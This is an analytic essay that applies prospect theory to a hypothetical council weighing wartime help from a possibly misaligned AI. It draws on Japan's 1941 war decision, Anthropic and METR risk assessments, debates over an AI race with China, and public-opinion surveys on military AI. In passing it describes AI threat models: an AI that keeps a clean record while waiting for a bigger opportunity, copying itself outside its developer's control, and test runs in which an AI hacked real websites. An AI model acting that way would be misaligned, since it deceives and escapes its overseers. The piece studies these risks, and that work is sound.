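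The argument also relies on loss aversion, which cancels out of the 1992 formulas when both options are losses, as they were from the army's position. This objection is partly about labels, because Kobayashi uses the term broadly enough to include risk-taking over losses. But the formulas favour war because of diminishing sensitivity and the extra weight given to a sure loss, and Kobayashi says little about how sure the army thought the loss was or how likely it thought defeat was.

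Other writers on the decision avoid calling it inevitable. Tsuneki (2019), introducing a symposium on Makino's book and another by Toshikazu Inoue, wrote that both books looked for ways the war could have been prevented. Both connected the leaders' readiness to take a risky option with the lack of anyone clearly in charge. According to the *Data commentary* from JACAR, Japan's archive of Asian historical records, Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe called four ministers to his house as late as 12 October to discuss the advantages and disadvantages of war. Tojo replaced Konoe later that month.

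### Other explanations

Levi and Whyte used the empire Japan wanted as the reference point, while Kobayashi used the army's position at the end of November. Both are plausible, and both make compromise look like a loss. But the researchers chose them after the event, knowing that Japan had gambled. Had Japan withdrawn instead, they could have argued just as plausibly that its leaders had accepted decline and were unwilling to risk what remained. Kobayashi concedes that prospect theory has no theory of framing, so an analyst has to infer from the historical facts whether people saw gains or losses.

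Japan's leaders may also have thought their odds were better than they look now. In July 1941 Yoshimichi Hara, who spoke for the Emperor at conferences, called Germany's war with the Soviet Union "the chance of a lifetime for Japan", though he wanted to attack the Soviet Union and avoid war with America. Many officers believed that Americans were too comfortable and divided to endure a long war. Leaders who overestimate their chances will gamble even if they weight probabilities perfectly. It is hard to separate that mistake from the certainty effect in the transcripts, because the leaders rarely put numbers on their chances.

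Panic is a less convincing explanation. In *A Cognitive Analysis of Japan's 1941 Decision for War*, Levi and Tetlock compared the leaders' statements from early and late in the crisis. If stress had degraded the leaders' thinking, their later statements should have been simpler, but Levi and Tetlock found only weak evidence of this.

Domestic politics explains part of the decision without any theory of risk. The army regarded a war with the United States as the navy's business and made no real assessment of America as an enemy. It saw no reason to worry as long as the navy did not say outright that it could not win. In *An Introduction to the Political Economy of the War between Japan and the United States*, Saito (2015) explains the war through the interests of rival organisations and the divided authority in Japan's system of government. Under that system, discussions could produce a disastrous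 gamble that hardly anyone favoured on its merits.

The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Record quotes, raises the objection most relevant to the faction. Sagan considered the decision rational in the ordinary sense of consistently pursuing one's aims, and described the conferences as a "prolonged, agonizing debate between two repugnant alternatives". Record took a similar view. He argued that Washington's terms amounted to giving up the empire and that no great power would have accepted them.

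Suppose the leaders thought war had a 90% chance of ending in ruin. Under the expected-value rule, they should have fought only if submission was at least 90% as bad as ruin. Under the 1992 formulas, they would have fought if it was at least about 75% as bad. Prospect theory therefore changes the answer only for leaders who thought submission was between about 75% and 90% as bad as ruin. Nagano said in September that Japan faced national ruin whether it fought or submitted, which would make submission about as bad as ruin. If he meant it, the expected-value rule already favored war, and the certainty effect isn't needed to explain his choice.

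He may have meant it less literally. Japan would have lost its empire by submitting, but in defeat it lost the empire and, by the end of the war, much of the country as well. Kobayashi uses this comparison to argue that a rational army would have withdrawn, but it shows only that submission was the smaller loss. Whether submitting was better than fighting also depends on the chance of winning and on how much the leaders cared about honour.

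Another explanation is that Japan was fighting a preventive war. *The Pacific War*, a chapter in a Waseda University study of such wars, argues that Japan's leaders saw their power declining, believed that only war could stop the decline, and hoped for a short one. In late 1941 Japan had about 70% of the tonnage of the US fleet, and its navy correctly expected this to fall to 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. If war was coming anyway, it was better to fight in 1941 with a poor chance of winning than in 1944 with almost none.

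This reasoning is sound if war really was coming anyway. Leaving that condition unstated is most harmful here, because a government that treats a possible war as certain has a reason to start it. One of the lessons Record drew from 1941 is that believing war is inevitable can easily make it so.

### From Japan to the faction

Japan's leaders were not choosing whether to accept help. The danger in their gamble came from the enemy they attacked, and their ally, Germany, was no threat to them. Britain's alliance with the Soviet Union after June 1941 is a closer comparison in one respect, because Britain accepted help from a government that had supplied Hitler with grain and raw materials until that month. But the Soviet Union was by then fighting for its own survival, so it had a strong reason to keep its side of the bargain. The council can't assume that a misaligned AI would have such a reason.

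The worst outcomes also differ in size. Defeat cost Japan its empire and a great many lives, but the country survived. A council that expects an AI catastrophe to kill everyone has a lower stake ratio than Nagano did, unless it thinks defeat would be nearly as bad. On the 1992 estimates, certainty pushes a council towards the gamble only when the ratio is fairly high. Japan's leaders thought both outcomes ruinous, so their decision can't show how a council with a low ratio would behave.

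The part of this case that carries over best is how the leaders came to treat a conditional decline as certain. They did so even though they were a small group with the facts and access to economists, and had several months of formal meetings in which to ask what the decline depended on. This is consistent with laboratory results suggesting that wording affects politicians at least as much as other people, but the transcripts show leaders making this mistake with their own country at stake.

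Foreign policy rarely offers a risk-free option, because even keeping things as they are involves risk, according to notes on adambrown.info about the work of the political scientist Jack Levy. The council's general can't guarantee defeat the way an experimenter can guarantee $30, so the extra weight on certainty applies only if the council believes defeat is certain, which is almost never strictly true.

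The case can't show how large the effect is, because nobody wrote down probabilities. It is also weak evidence of how often leaders gamble when they think decline is certain, since researchers study 1941 because Japan gambled and lost. To measure how far a sure loss pushes leaders towards a gamble, they would also need the records of governments that faced a similar decline and accepted it.

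## How the wording of the AI danger changes its weight

The thresholds so far assume a numerical chance of betrayal, like the 30% the council's engineer gave, but real assessments of AI systems rarely include one. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the AI company Anthropic's assessment of its own models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

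### What "low" means in numbers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) grades its claims in words. For example, Anthropic thinks it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed, and "somewhat likely" that safeguards would limit the harm if they did. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains that the company multiplies the probability of each kind of misalignment by the expected harm if it occurs and by the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. He accepts the multiplication but doubts that anyone can measure the factors.

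The council could try to assign probabilities to these phrases. Suppose one member reads "very unlikely" as 1% and "somewhat likely" as 75%, while another reads them as 10% and 55%. If the harm is C, the first member puts the risk at 0.25% and the second at 4.5%, eighteen times as high. With a stake ratio of 1%, the faction would accept the AI's help at a risk of 0.25% and refuse it at 4.5%, under both the expected-value rule and the 1992 formulas.

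Professionals also disagree about what such words mean. In 1951, American intelligence analysts warned that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

People may also read a word like "low" differently depending on how bad the outcome is. Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, reviewed evidence that people's judgments of how likely an outcome is depend on how good or bad it is. She attributed this to the unequal consequences of guessing too high and guessing too low. The council might therefore take "a low risk of extinction" to mean a higher probability than "a low risk of rain".

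Even if everyone agreed on a number for "low", the council couldn't apply it to its own AI. METR's reviewers accepted the rating mainly because the models had limited abilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training, and an AI that could change the course of a war would not have those limits.

A risk can also rise while its rating stays low. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, this time from AI that speeds up AI research. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

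Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic had raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz, the company's individual claims still implied "very low", and it chose the higher grade because it had become less certain. The 1992 formulas don't account for that kind of doubt, although Tversky and Kahneman noted in 1981 that vagueness can change a decision weight.

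The council can count past incidents. Mowshowitz writes that in one of Anthropic's tests, the AI had unintended access to the open internet in 141,006 runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. That is about one known incident per 47,000 runs. The company noticed this only in a later review, so the count may be incomplete, and hacking a website is weak evidence of what an AI would do with an army.

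The council could also use a personal estimate. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports one from a senior employee of the same company. But that estimate concerns AI in general rather than one system, and "more than 10%" gives no upper limit.

### Described risks and experienced risks

If the engineer does give a number and it is very small, the council may exaggerate the risk or ignore it. When the stated risk is 0.1%, a council that follows the 1992 formulas accepts the AI's help only if defeat is at least 0.4% as bad as catastrophe, four times the ratio that expected value requires. A council that ignores the risk accepts the help no matter how mild the defeat would be.

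Which of these happens may depend on whether the members picture the catastrophe. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* proposes a model in which people evaluate an option by imagining how it might turn out, and extreme outcomes come to mind more often than their probability warrants. A member who has imagined the catastrophe in detail would give it too much weight.

People's choices also depend on how they learned about the risk. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig and colleagues gave some participants the odds in writing. Others clicked buttons that drew outcomes at random, as often as they liked, before making one real choice. Offered a sure loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32, 64% of those who read the odds took the sure loss, compared with 28% of those who had sampled. The typical sampler drew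 only about 15 times in all, and a rare loss often fails to appear in so few draws.

A council that has already used the AI for small jobs is in the same position as the samplers. If each use carried a separate 2% chance of betrayal, there would be a 74% chance of 15 uses without incident. An AI that was waiting for a more valuable opportunity would be even more likely to have a clean record. And no council's sample can include an AI catastrophe that kills everyone.

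The same experiment suggests that experience makes people less cautious only when the bad outcome is rare. Offered a sure loss of 3 or an 80% chance of losing 4, 28% of the readers and 56% of the samplers took the sure loss. The rare event here was losing nothing, and the samplers gave it less weight than the readers did.

Small samples were the main cause of the difference. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people and found that part of the difference remained even when the samples matched the true odds. An engineer who has worked with the AI for years may therefore worry less about a 5% risk than council members who read the number in a briefing, even if they all believe the figure.

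### Safeguards that halve the risk

The engineer might offer a safeguard that lowers the risk without removing it. In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 Stanford students to imagine an insurance policy that they found barely worth its price. The insurer then offered "probabilistic insurance" at half the premium. If damage occurred on an odd day of the month, the customer would pay the other half and the insurer would cover the loss. If it occurred on an even day, the insurer would refund the payment and the customer would bear the loss. Eighty percent of the students said they would not buy it.

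Under expected utility theory, a risk-averse person should prefer this policy to full cover. Let p be the chance of damage, and set utility at 1 for no loss and 0 for an uninsured loss. Full cover is barely worth its price, so having paid the whole premium must have a utility of 1 − p. Half the premium hurts a risk-averse person less than half as much, so having paid half has a utility above 1 − p/2. The new policy gives a p/2 chance of 0, a p/2 chance of 1 − p, and a 1 − p chance of having paid only half. Its expected utility is therefore more than:

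(p/2)(1 − p) + (1 − p)(1 − p/2) = 1 − p

Decision weights fit the students' answers better than the utility of full cover does. They also explain why most people would pay more to remove the only bullet in Russian roulette than to remove one of four.

Kahneman and Tversky admitted that insurance that covers accidents only on odd days might seem contrived, but noted that a burglar alarm or a new set of tyres also reduces a risk without eliminating it. People do buy alarms, so the aversion to partial protection can't be absolute. But a later survey by Wakker, Thaler and Tversky (1997) used a less contrived policy, with a 1% chance that the insurer would not pay, and people wanted more than 20% off the premium to accept it.

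For the council, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% and the engineer can halve it:

| Chance of catastrophe | Decision weight | Equally bad sure loss (C = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 41 |
| 25% | 0.29 | 25 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

Cutting the risk from 50% to 25% lowers its weight by 0.16, and removing the rest lowers it by 0.29. Each step saves 25 in expected value, but under the formulas the council would accept a sure loss of up to about 16 for the first step and about 25 for the second. If a safeguard cut the risk from 50% to 25% but the faction lost 20 because it delayed the AI's help, the formulas predict that the council would reject it, although the expected saving is larger than the loss.

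Dislike of partial protection can also lead the council to refuse the AI altogether. Suppose defeat is a tenth as bad as catastrophe, and a safeguard cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 7.5%. Accepting now has the better expected value, because the risk is below the 10% threshold. Under the 1992 formulas the threshold is 6.6%, so the council still refuses. Under the later average estimates it is 11%, so the council accepts.

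Describing the safeguard as full protection against one danger would probably make it more popular, as happened with Slovic's hypothetical vaccine. Anthropic's report covers eight ways a misaligned model could cause catastrophe, and *making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists them. One is that the AI copies itself to computers outside the company's control. If all eight were equally likely, preventing this one would cut the total risk by only an eighth, even though "it cannot escape" sounds like safety. Mowshowitz objects that the eight may not include the one that matters.

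### "75% safe" or "25% catastrophic"

"75% safe" and "25% catastrophic" describe the same risk from the AI. In Tversky and Kahneman's original disease problem, 72% of people chose the sure option when the programmes were described in terms of lives saved, and 22% did when they were described in terms of deaths. If the council hears both of its options described by what would be saved, it should likewise lean towards the sure defeat, so calling the AI "75% safe" would make its help less attractive.

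Under the 1992 formulas, a council that sees both options as losses accepts a 25% risk of catastrophe when the stake ratio is above 0.25. If it counts everything short of catastrophe as a gain, it accepts that risk only when the ratio is above 0.47. A faction that considers defeat a third as bad as catastrophe would accept in the first case and refuse in the second.

However, an engineer would usually reword only his own half of the briefing, while the general went on talking about defeat. "75% safe" may then simply make the AI sound better. In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky described a study by McNeil and colleagues on treatments for lung cancer. Of 100 patients who had surgery, 10 died during treatment, but more survived for five years than with radiation, which killed nobody during treatment. Radiation was preferred by 18% of people when the results were given as numbers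 of survivors, and by 44% when they were given as numbers of deaths.

In the cancer problem, the positive wording made people more willing to risk an early death for better prospects later. Accepting the AI is a similar choice, but the cancer patients had no sure loss to avoid. The disease problem includes a sure loss, but it rewords both options. Calling the AI "75% safe" probably makes people more likely to accept it if only the engineer uses positive wording, and less likely if the general also describes defeat by what the country would keep.

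### Two per cent at a time

Suppose the faction will lose the war unless it uses the AI in all 50 operations, each with an independent 2% chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

With D = 50 and C = 100, a plan to complete all 50 operations has an expected loss of 64, worse than the sure loss of 50 from defeat, so the faction should refuse at the start. But if the council considers only the next operation, it compares a 2% risk with sure defeat and goes ahead. The 1992 formulas raise the weight of the 2% risk to 0.062, but the council still goes ahead whenever defeat is more than about 4% as bad as catastrophe. It can approve all 50 operations one at a time without ever deciding to accept the total risk of 64%. If it survives the first 16, continuing becomes the better choice even under expected value, because the remaining risk has fallen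 just below 50%.

People underestimate how small risks add up. *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red. Most chose the first bet, although the second was slightly more likely to win (52% versus 50%). They seemed to start from the 10% and adjust too little.

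Stating a risk cumulatively can change what people intend to do. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) told some students the chance of a serious car accident on a single trip and others the chance over a lifetime of driving. About 39% of those who saw the lifetime figure expected to wear seat belts more, compared with fewer than 10% of those who saw the single-trip figure, though these were intentions rather than observed behavior.

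People also tend to make decisions one at a time when they should combine them. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The most popular pair, chosen by 73%, was the sure gain with the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The least popular pair, the risky gain with the sure loss, is better by $10 in both cases, and everyone in another group chose it when shown the combined outcomes.

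The cumulative figure of 64% over 50 operations should therefore make the council more cautious, but it is correct only if each operation carries a separate 2% risk. The danger may instead be a 2% chance that the AI has been hostile all along, in which case 50 operations are no riskier in total than one. Misaligned aims would persist from one operation to the next, so the true figure may be much closer to 2% than to 64%. An engineer who gives a risk per use has to say whether the risk arises anew with each use or comes from a single uncertainty about the AI's aims.

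### Counting the loss of control

So far, accepting the AI's help has meant a loss only if the AI turns hostile. But the faction would also have to hand over some control of its forces, so a critic could describe accepting as a sure loss with a chance of something worse. Kahneman and Tversky thought people naturally divide prospects in this way. For example, people would see a 40% chance of losing 400 and a 60% chance of losing 100 as a sure loss of 100 and a 40% chance of losing another 300.

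Let L be the loss from giving up control. Under the 1992 formulas, the council accepts if:

w(q) < (D^0.88 − L^0.88)/(C^0.88 − L^0.88)

With D = 50, C = 100 and L = 20, the threshold falls from 64% to 41%, while the expected-value threshold falls less, from 50% to 37.5%. Certainty no longer counts only for or against defeat, because accepting the AI's help also brings a sure loss. If the council thinks losing control is as bad as losing the war, it should refuse the help whatever q is.

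Adding L corrects the calculation if a government values command of its army for its own sake, or could not take command back after the war, because the simple model omitted that loss. But if control matters only because the AI might misuse it, q already covers the danger, and adding L counts it twice.

An advocate of the AI could reply by describing the handover as an insurance premium. Kahneman and Tversky reported in *Choices, Values, and Frames* that 80% of people preferred a 25% chance of losing $200 to a sure loss of $50, but only 35% refused to pay $50 for insurance against that same risk. Losing an army's independence is much harder to think of as a premium, and no experiment has tested whether this wording would change people's choices in that case. An opponent of the AI could likewise call surrender the premium on insurance against extinction.

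## Rival powers and AI risk in public argument and opinion surveys

The closest real counterpart to the council's choice is the argument over whether the United States should slow its development of AI. Opponents of slowing down often present the two dangers much as the general and the engineer did, treating a Chinese victory as certain if America holds back and an AI catastrophe as only possible.

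In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, publicly agreed. The next day President Donald Trump played down the idea, saying the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" but feared that losing the American edge "would be a national security threat". Rendall and colleagues report that a month earlier Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

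Trump also said that people warning about AI were "bringing up things that won't happen". A leader who believes that puts q near zero, so the expected-value rule favours carrying on even if defeat would be mild. The certainty effect matters for leaders who accept that the danger is real but race anyway, perhaps tolerating what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls "a double-digit risk of losing control".

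Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google backed a coordinated slowdown. If a rival power slows down too, caution no longer means defeat. Amodei and Altman had both argued earlier that a more democratic world depended on democracies building the most powerful AI first.

### What the rival's victory depends on

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the case for racing before attacking it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the most capable humans at every kind of mental work. The case rests on four assumptions:

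- Someone can build AGI soon.
- Whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world.
- A country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
- A rival is racing for it, or probably will.

Defeat is certain only if all four conditions are certain. If each were 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all were true would be about 41%. The general's forecast of what will happen "if war comes" also sounds more certain than its conditions allow.

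Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt the decisive advantage most. Very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that has only today's systems, but not one that is a few months behind. They also think AI companies are unlikely to be secure enough any time soon to stop a determined rival state from stealing the leader's model. A rival facing permanent defeat might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. If AI started improving itself very quickly, humans might lose control of it, and then no country would have the advantage.

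They also doubted that China was racing. In 2025 they pointed out that governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were giving away many leading models. Rendall and colleagues still found the evidence for a race unclear in October 2026. There is also evidence for a race. Roussel and colleagues note that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes a ban, cited the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a plan to reach superintelligence and more than $53 billion in investment.

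### How the rival responds

Supporters of racing describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from payoffs that fit this description. They then lower the payoff when both race, because the dangers are greater than supporters admit, and the payoff for racing alone, because winning may not bring domination. One country's payoffs become:

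| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but in this table it is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. The case against racing therefore depends on how the rival reacts.

Suppose the rival is certain to race if the country does, so that racing scores 1. If the rival would race with probability r when the country holds back, holding back scores 3 × (1 − r), which is greater than 1 when r is below two thirds. The country should therefore hold back at r = 50% and race at r = 85%. The two-thirds threshold is only an illustration, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the payoffs beyond their order. They take no position on what to do if the rival is certain to race regardless, a condition they call unrealistic. They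 also suggest that a country which assumes its rival will race may cause it to.

Roussel and colleagues' model shows why the predictability of the race matters. Take two states that start level, with the loser getting nothing. Racing gives a state an advantage over one that pauses but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. The formulas in their appendix give the following results, with the cost of catastrophe converted into a stake ratio:

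| Uncertainty about the technology | Chance that a racing state beats a pausing one | Pauses if its rival does, at stake ratios below | Pauses even if its rival races, at stake ratios below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 82% | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Higher | 68% | 0.57 | 0.32 |

When the outcome of the race is more predictable, defeat has to be much milder relative to catastrophe before a state that follows expected value will pause. Such a state gives certainty no extra weight. It races more readily because pausing is more likely to lose it the race. A government that becomes bolder as defeat becomes more certain may therefore be reasoning correctly. Only a change larger than the probabilities justify would point to the certainty effect.

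### Several dangers at once

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers: being overtaken, provoking a war and losing control of AI, whereas the slogan presents racing as a single gamble. A side that races may still be overtaken.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways that racing could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. An AI with conflicting aims could seize power, or the people controlling an obedient AI could misuse it. A rival could attack first to avoid being left behind. Rapid changes could break down one institution after another, or people could gradually hand over control to AI systems. If each had an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. Solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their makers intend, would remove only the first danger and lower the total to about 19%. However, the risks may not be independent.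 For example, misuse becomes more likely if AI turns out to be easy to control.

Holding back also carries AI risk, since the rival's system could go wrong. Suppose that holding back leaves a 70% chance that the rival wins and a 10% chance of catastrophe. Racing cuts the rival's chance to 40% but raises the chance of catastrophe to 30%. With D = 50 and C = 100, the expected loss is 45 from holding back and 50 from racing, so holding back is slightly better. The 1992 formulas also narrowly favour holding back. The slogan leaves out most of these figures and compares certain defeat with a 30% chance of catastrophe. The expected loss is then 50 from holding back and 30 from racing, so racing looks much better.

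The example can also favour racing. If the rival is racing anyway, most of the AI danger may exist whatever the country does. If the chance of catastrophe were already 25% without the country racing, holding back would have an expected loss of 60, and racing would be the better choice.

Some people see the danger from AI as a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays argued for an American lead, wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could give up part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed both that the United States could reach superintelligence without China attacking first and that Washington would then make safety a priority. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to use and study each generation of AI before the next replaces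 it.

### Surveys about military AI

Researchers have asked the public about AI weapons since at least 2013, when the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that most Americans, including most military personnel, opposed fully autonomous ones. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, repeated a version of her question but told some people, for example, that the weapons were more effective than other weapons or would protect American troops. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary.

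In *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected to the method, arguing that researchers trying to measure the public conscience should not prompt people at all. Horowitz answered in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* that he had only tested whether context changes opinions. He acknowledged that his sample did not represent the population and that no version of the survey described the weapons as worse than the alternatives. The result is unsurprising under any theory of choice, because a more effective weapon is a better reason to accept a risk.

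*American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup poll in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39% supported it. When respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that strong support rose by 13 points to 25%, and that Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025.

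A rival with such weapons is a bigger threat, so people who weigh risks by expected value would also become more supportive. The change may therefore not be an effect of the slogan, although it looks like one. The question also included neither a probability of defeat nor the possibility that the weapons would turn on their owners.

*AI on the Battlefield?*, an experiment on 2,500 Americans, compared people who had read that other countries were developing lethal autonomous weapons with people who had not. Reading about either rivals or allies increased support for the weapons. Fear of defeat can't easily explain the effect of allies, so some people may not want their country to be left out. News of competition had no effect on support for international cooperation to limit such weapons, perhaps because people can want their country to keep up in a race and still want an agreement to end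 it.

*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, studied participants from the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Some read about a terrorist group and others about an aggressive state, and the researchers also varied what people learned about the risk of hitting the wrong target. Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, reports that the enemy's identity had no significant effect, but that information about the targeting risk changed people's answers similarly in all four countries.

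This is the only one of these studies that varied a danger from the weapon itself, and people responded to it. But hitting the wrong target is a much smaller danger than an AI turning on its users. People also can't infer much about the chance of defeat from the enemy's identity, so its lack of effect doesn't show that they would ignore a certain defeat.

### When people who fear AI support its military use

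*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the largest survey. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. People rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. People in every country rated the defence system the least appropriate.

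The researchers predicted that people who saw more risk in AI would support military AI less, but they supported it more. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of perceived risk was associated with 0.10 points more support. The increase was 0.45 points for each extra point of perceived benefits and 0.17 for each extra point of willingness to use military force. People who saw more risk were also more supportive of the defence system that kills without human intervention.

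Jungherr and colleagues suggest that people who think AI is dangerous may feel that their country needs it if other countries have it. They may also regard AI as important in general, and so rate both its risks and its benefits highly. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations with a survey that questions people only once.

The certainty effect alone can't explain the pattern. If D and C stay the same, a higher chance of catastrophe (q) always makes the AI's help less attractive under the 1992 formulas, however much weight people give to certain defeat. To fit the pattern, people who fear AI would also have to think a rival with AI is more dangerous, which raises D as well as q. The survey's risk questions covered job losses, manipulation of voters, loss of control over people's lives and threats to humanity's existence, so a high score need not mean that someone expects a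 military AI to betray its users.

### Polls about the lead over China

When polls ask people to choose between AI safety and the lead over China, respondents tend to choose safety. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered American voters, conducted from 3 to 7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if these might give China the lead. Republicans were less supportive than other voters, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it.

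The answers were similar a year earlier. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports that 62% of voters in March 2025 wanted "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation". Only 20% preferred fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even at greater risk. In the same month, a majority also supported keeping America's lead and slowing Chinese development.

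The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, found that nearly three quarters of American adults wanted slow, heavily regulated development. Just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that advanced AI was safe. Most people expected someone to build superhuman AI anyway, but this didn't persuade them that America should hurry.

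People can hold both these views and the ones in Gallup's weapons poll, although the two seem contradictory. In another part of Gallup's 2025 report, respondents also wanted the United States to advance in AI while keeping rules on safety and data security. Weapons and regulation are different subjects, and losing a lead in technology sounds less frightening than facing an enemy's autonomous weapons.

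The wording may contribute too. Gallup asked people to suppose that other countries had already built the weapons, and didn't mention any danger from the AI. Change Research presented stricter rules as certain and losing the lead as only possible. In each poll, the majority favored the side that was presented as certain, as the certainty effect predicts. But the polls differ in so many other ways that this is only suggestive.

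Voters may also judge losses from different starting points. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults, in which 36% thought China was ahead in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and a third weren't sure. People who think America is already behind may see no loss in staying there, like a council that has accepted defeat, while those who think it leads have something to lose. Pew found that 43% of adults considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important and 22% not too or not at all important. Its published results don't show whether people who thought America led were also the most likely to consider its leadership important.

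### An experiment to isolate the certainty effect

To isolate the certainty effect, an experiment would have to change whether defeat is certain without making either option better on average. It should also use the same people's answers to determine whether they object to the risk or to the AI itself.

Suppose researchers ask people to govern a country of 200 towns at war and assign each person at random to one of four groups. Two groups learn that defeat is certain, and the other two that it is 85% likely. In each pair, the AI offers one group a gamble and offers the other its help in return for a fixed number of towns.

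| Group | If they refuse the AI | If they accept it | Expected loss either way | Choice predicted by the 1992 formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure defeat, AI gamble | Lose 40 towns for certain | 40% chance of losing 100 | 40 | Accept |
| 85% defeat, AI gamble | 85% chance of losing 40 | 34% chance of losing 100 | 34 | Refuse |
| Sure defeat, AI payment | Lose 40 for certain | Lose 40 for certain | 40 | No preference |
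| 85% defeat, AI payment | 85% chance of losing 40 | Lose 34 for certain | 34 | Refuse |

The most important comparison is between the two groups facing an AI gamble. Both probabilities are 15% lower in one group than in the other and the losses are the same, so the independence axiom requires the same choice in both groups. If more people accept the AI when defeat is certain, that points to the certainty effect.

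Under the 1992 formulas, the gamble is about 12% less bad than certain defeat but about 10% worse than an 85% chance of defeat. With the later average estimates, the gamble is better in both cases, but its advantage shrinks from 18% to 3%. Both versions predict that fewer people in the 85% group will accept the gamble, but only the 1992 formulas predict that the majority will switch from accepting to refusing.

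When both options cost 40 towns for certain, neither is riskier, so a clear majority for either would mean that people care whether they lose towns to a human enemy or to an AI. In the remaining group, accepting the AI's help brings the certain loss. If people avoid certain losses in general, they should now prefer to fight on without the AI. If they simply favour its help, or dislike losing to a human enemy, they should accept the help as readily as when both options cost 40 towns.

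With about 390 people in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in acceptance from 60% to 50%. The real drop could be smaller, since sharper cuts in probability have tended to produce more reversals. Researchers could add a group choosing between a 25% chance of losing 40 towns and a 10% chance of losing 100. The 1992 formulas predict a much stronger preference for refusing in that group, but careless answers would be harder to rule out than in the 85% version.

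The problem should state each overall probability directly, because describing a 15% chance of peace as a separate first stage could produce pseudocertainty. Researchers should also ask participants afterwards how likely they thought defeat was. Many won't believe a general who says it is certain, and if they assume 90% instead, the experiment will understate the certainty effect.

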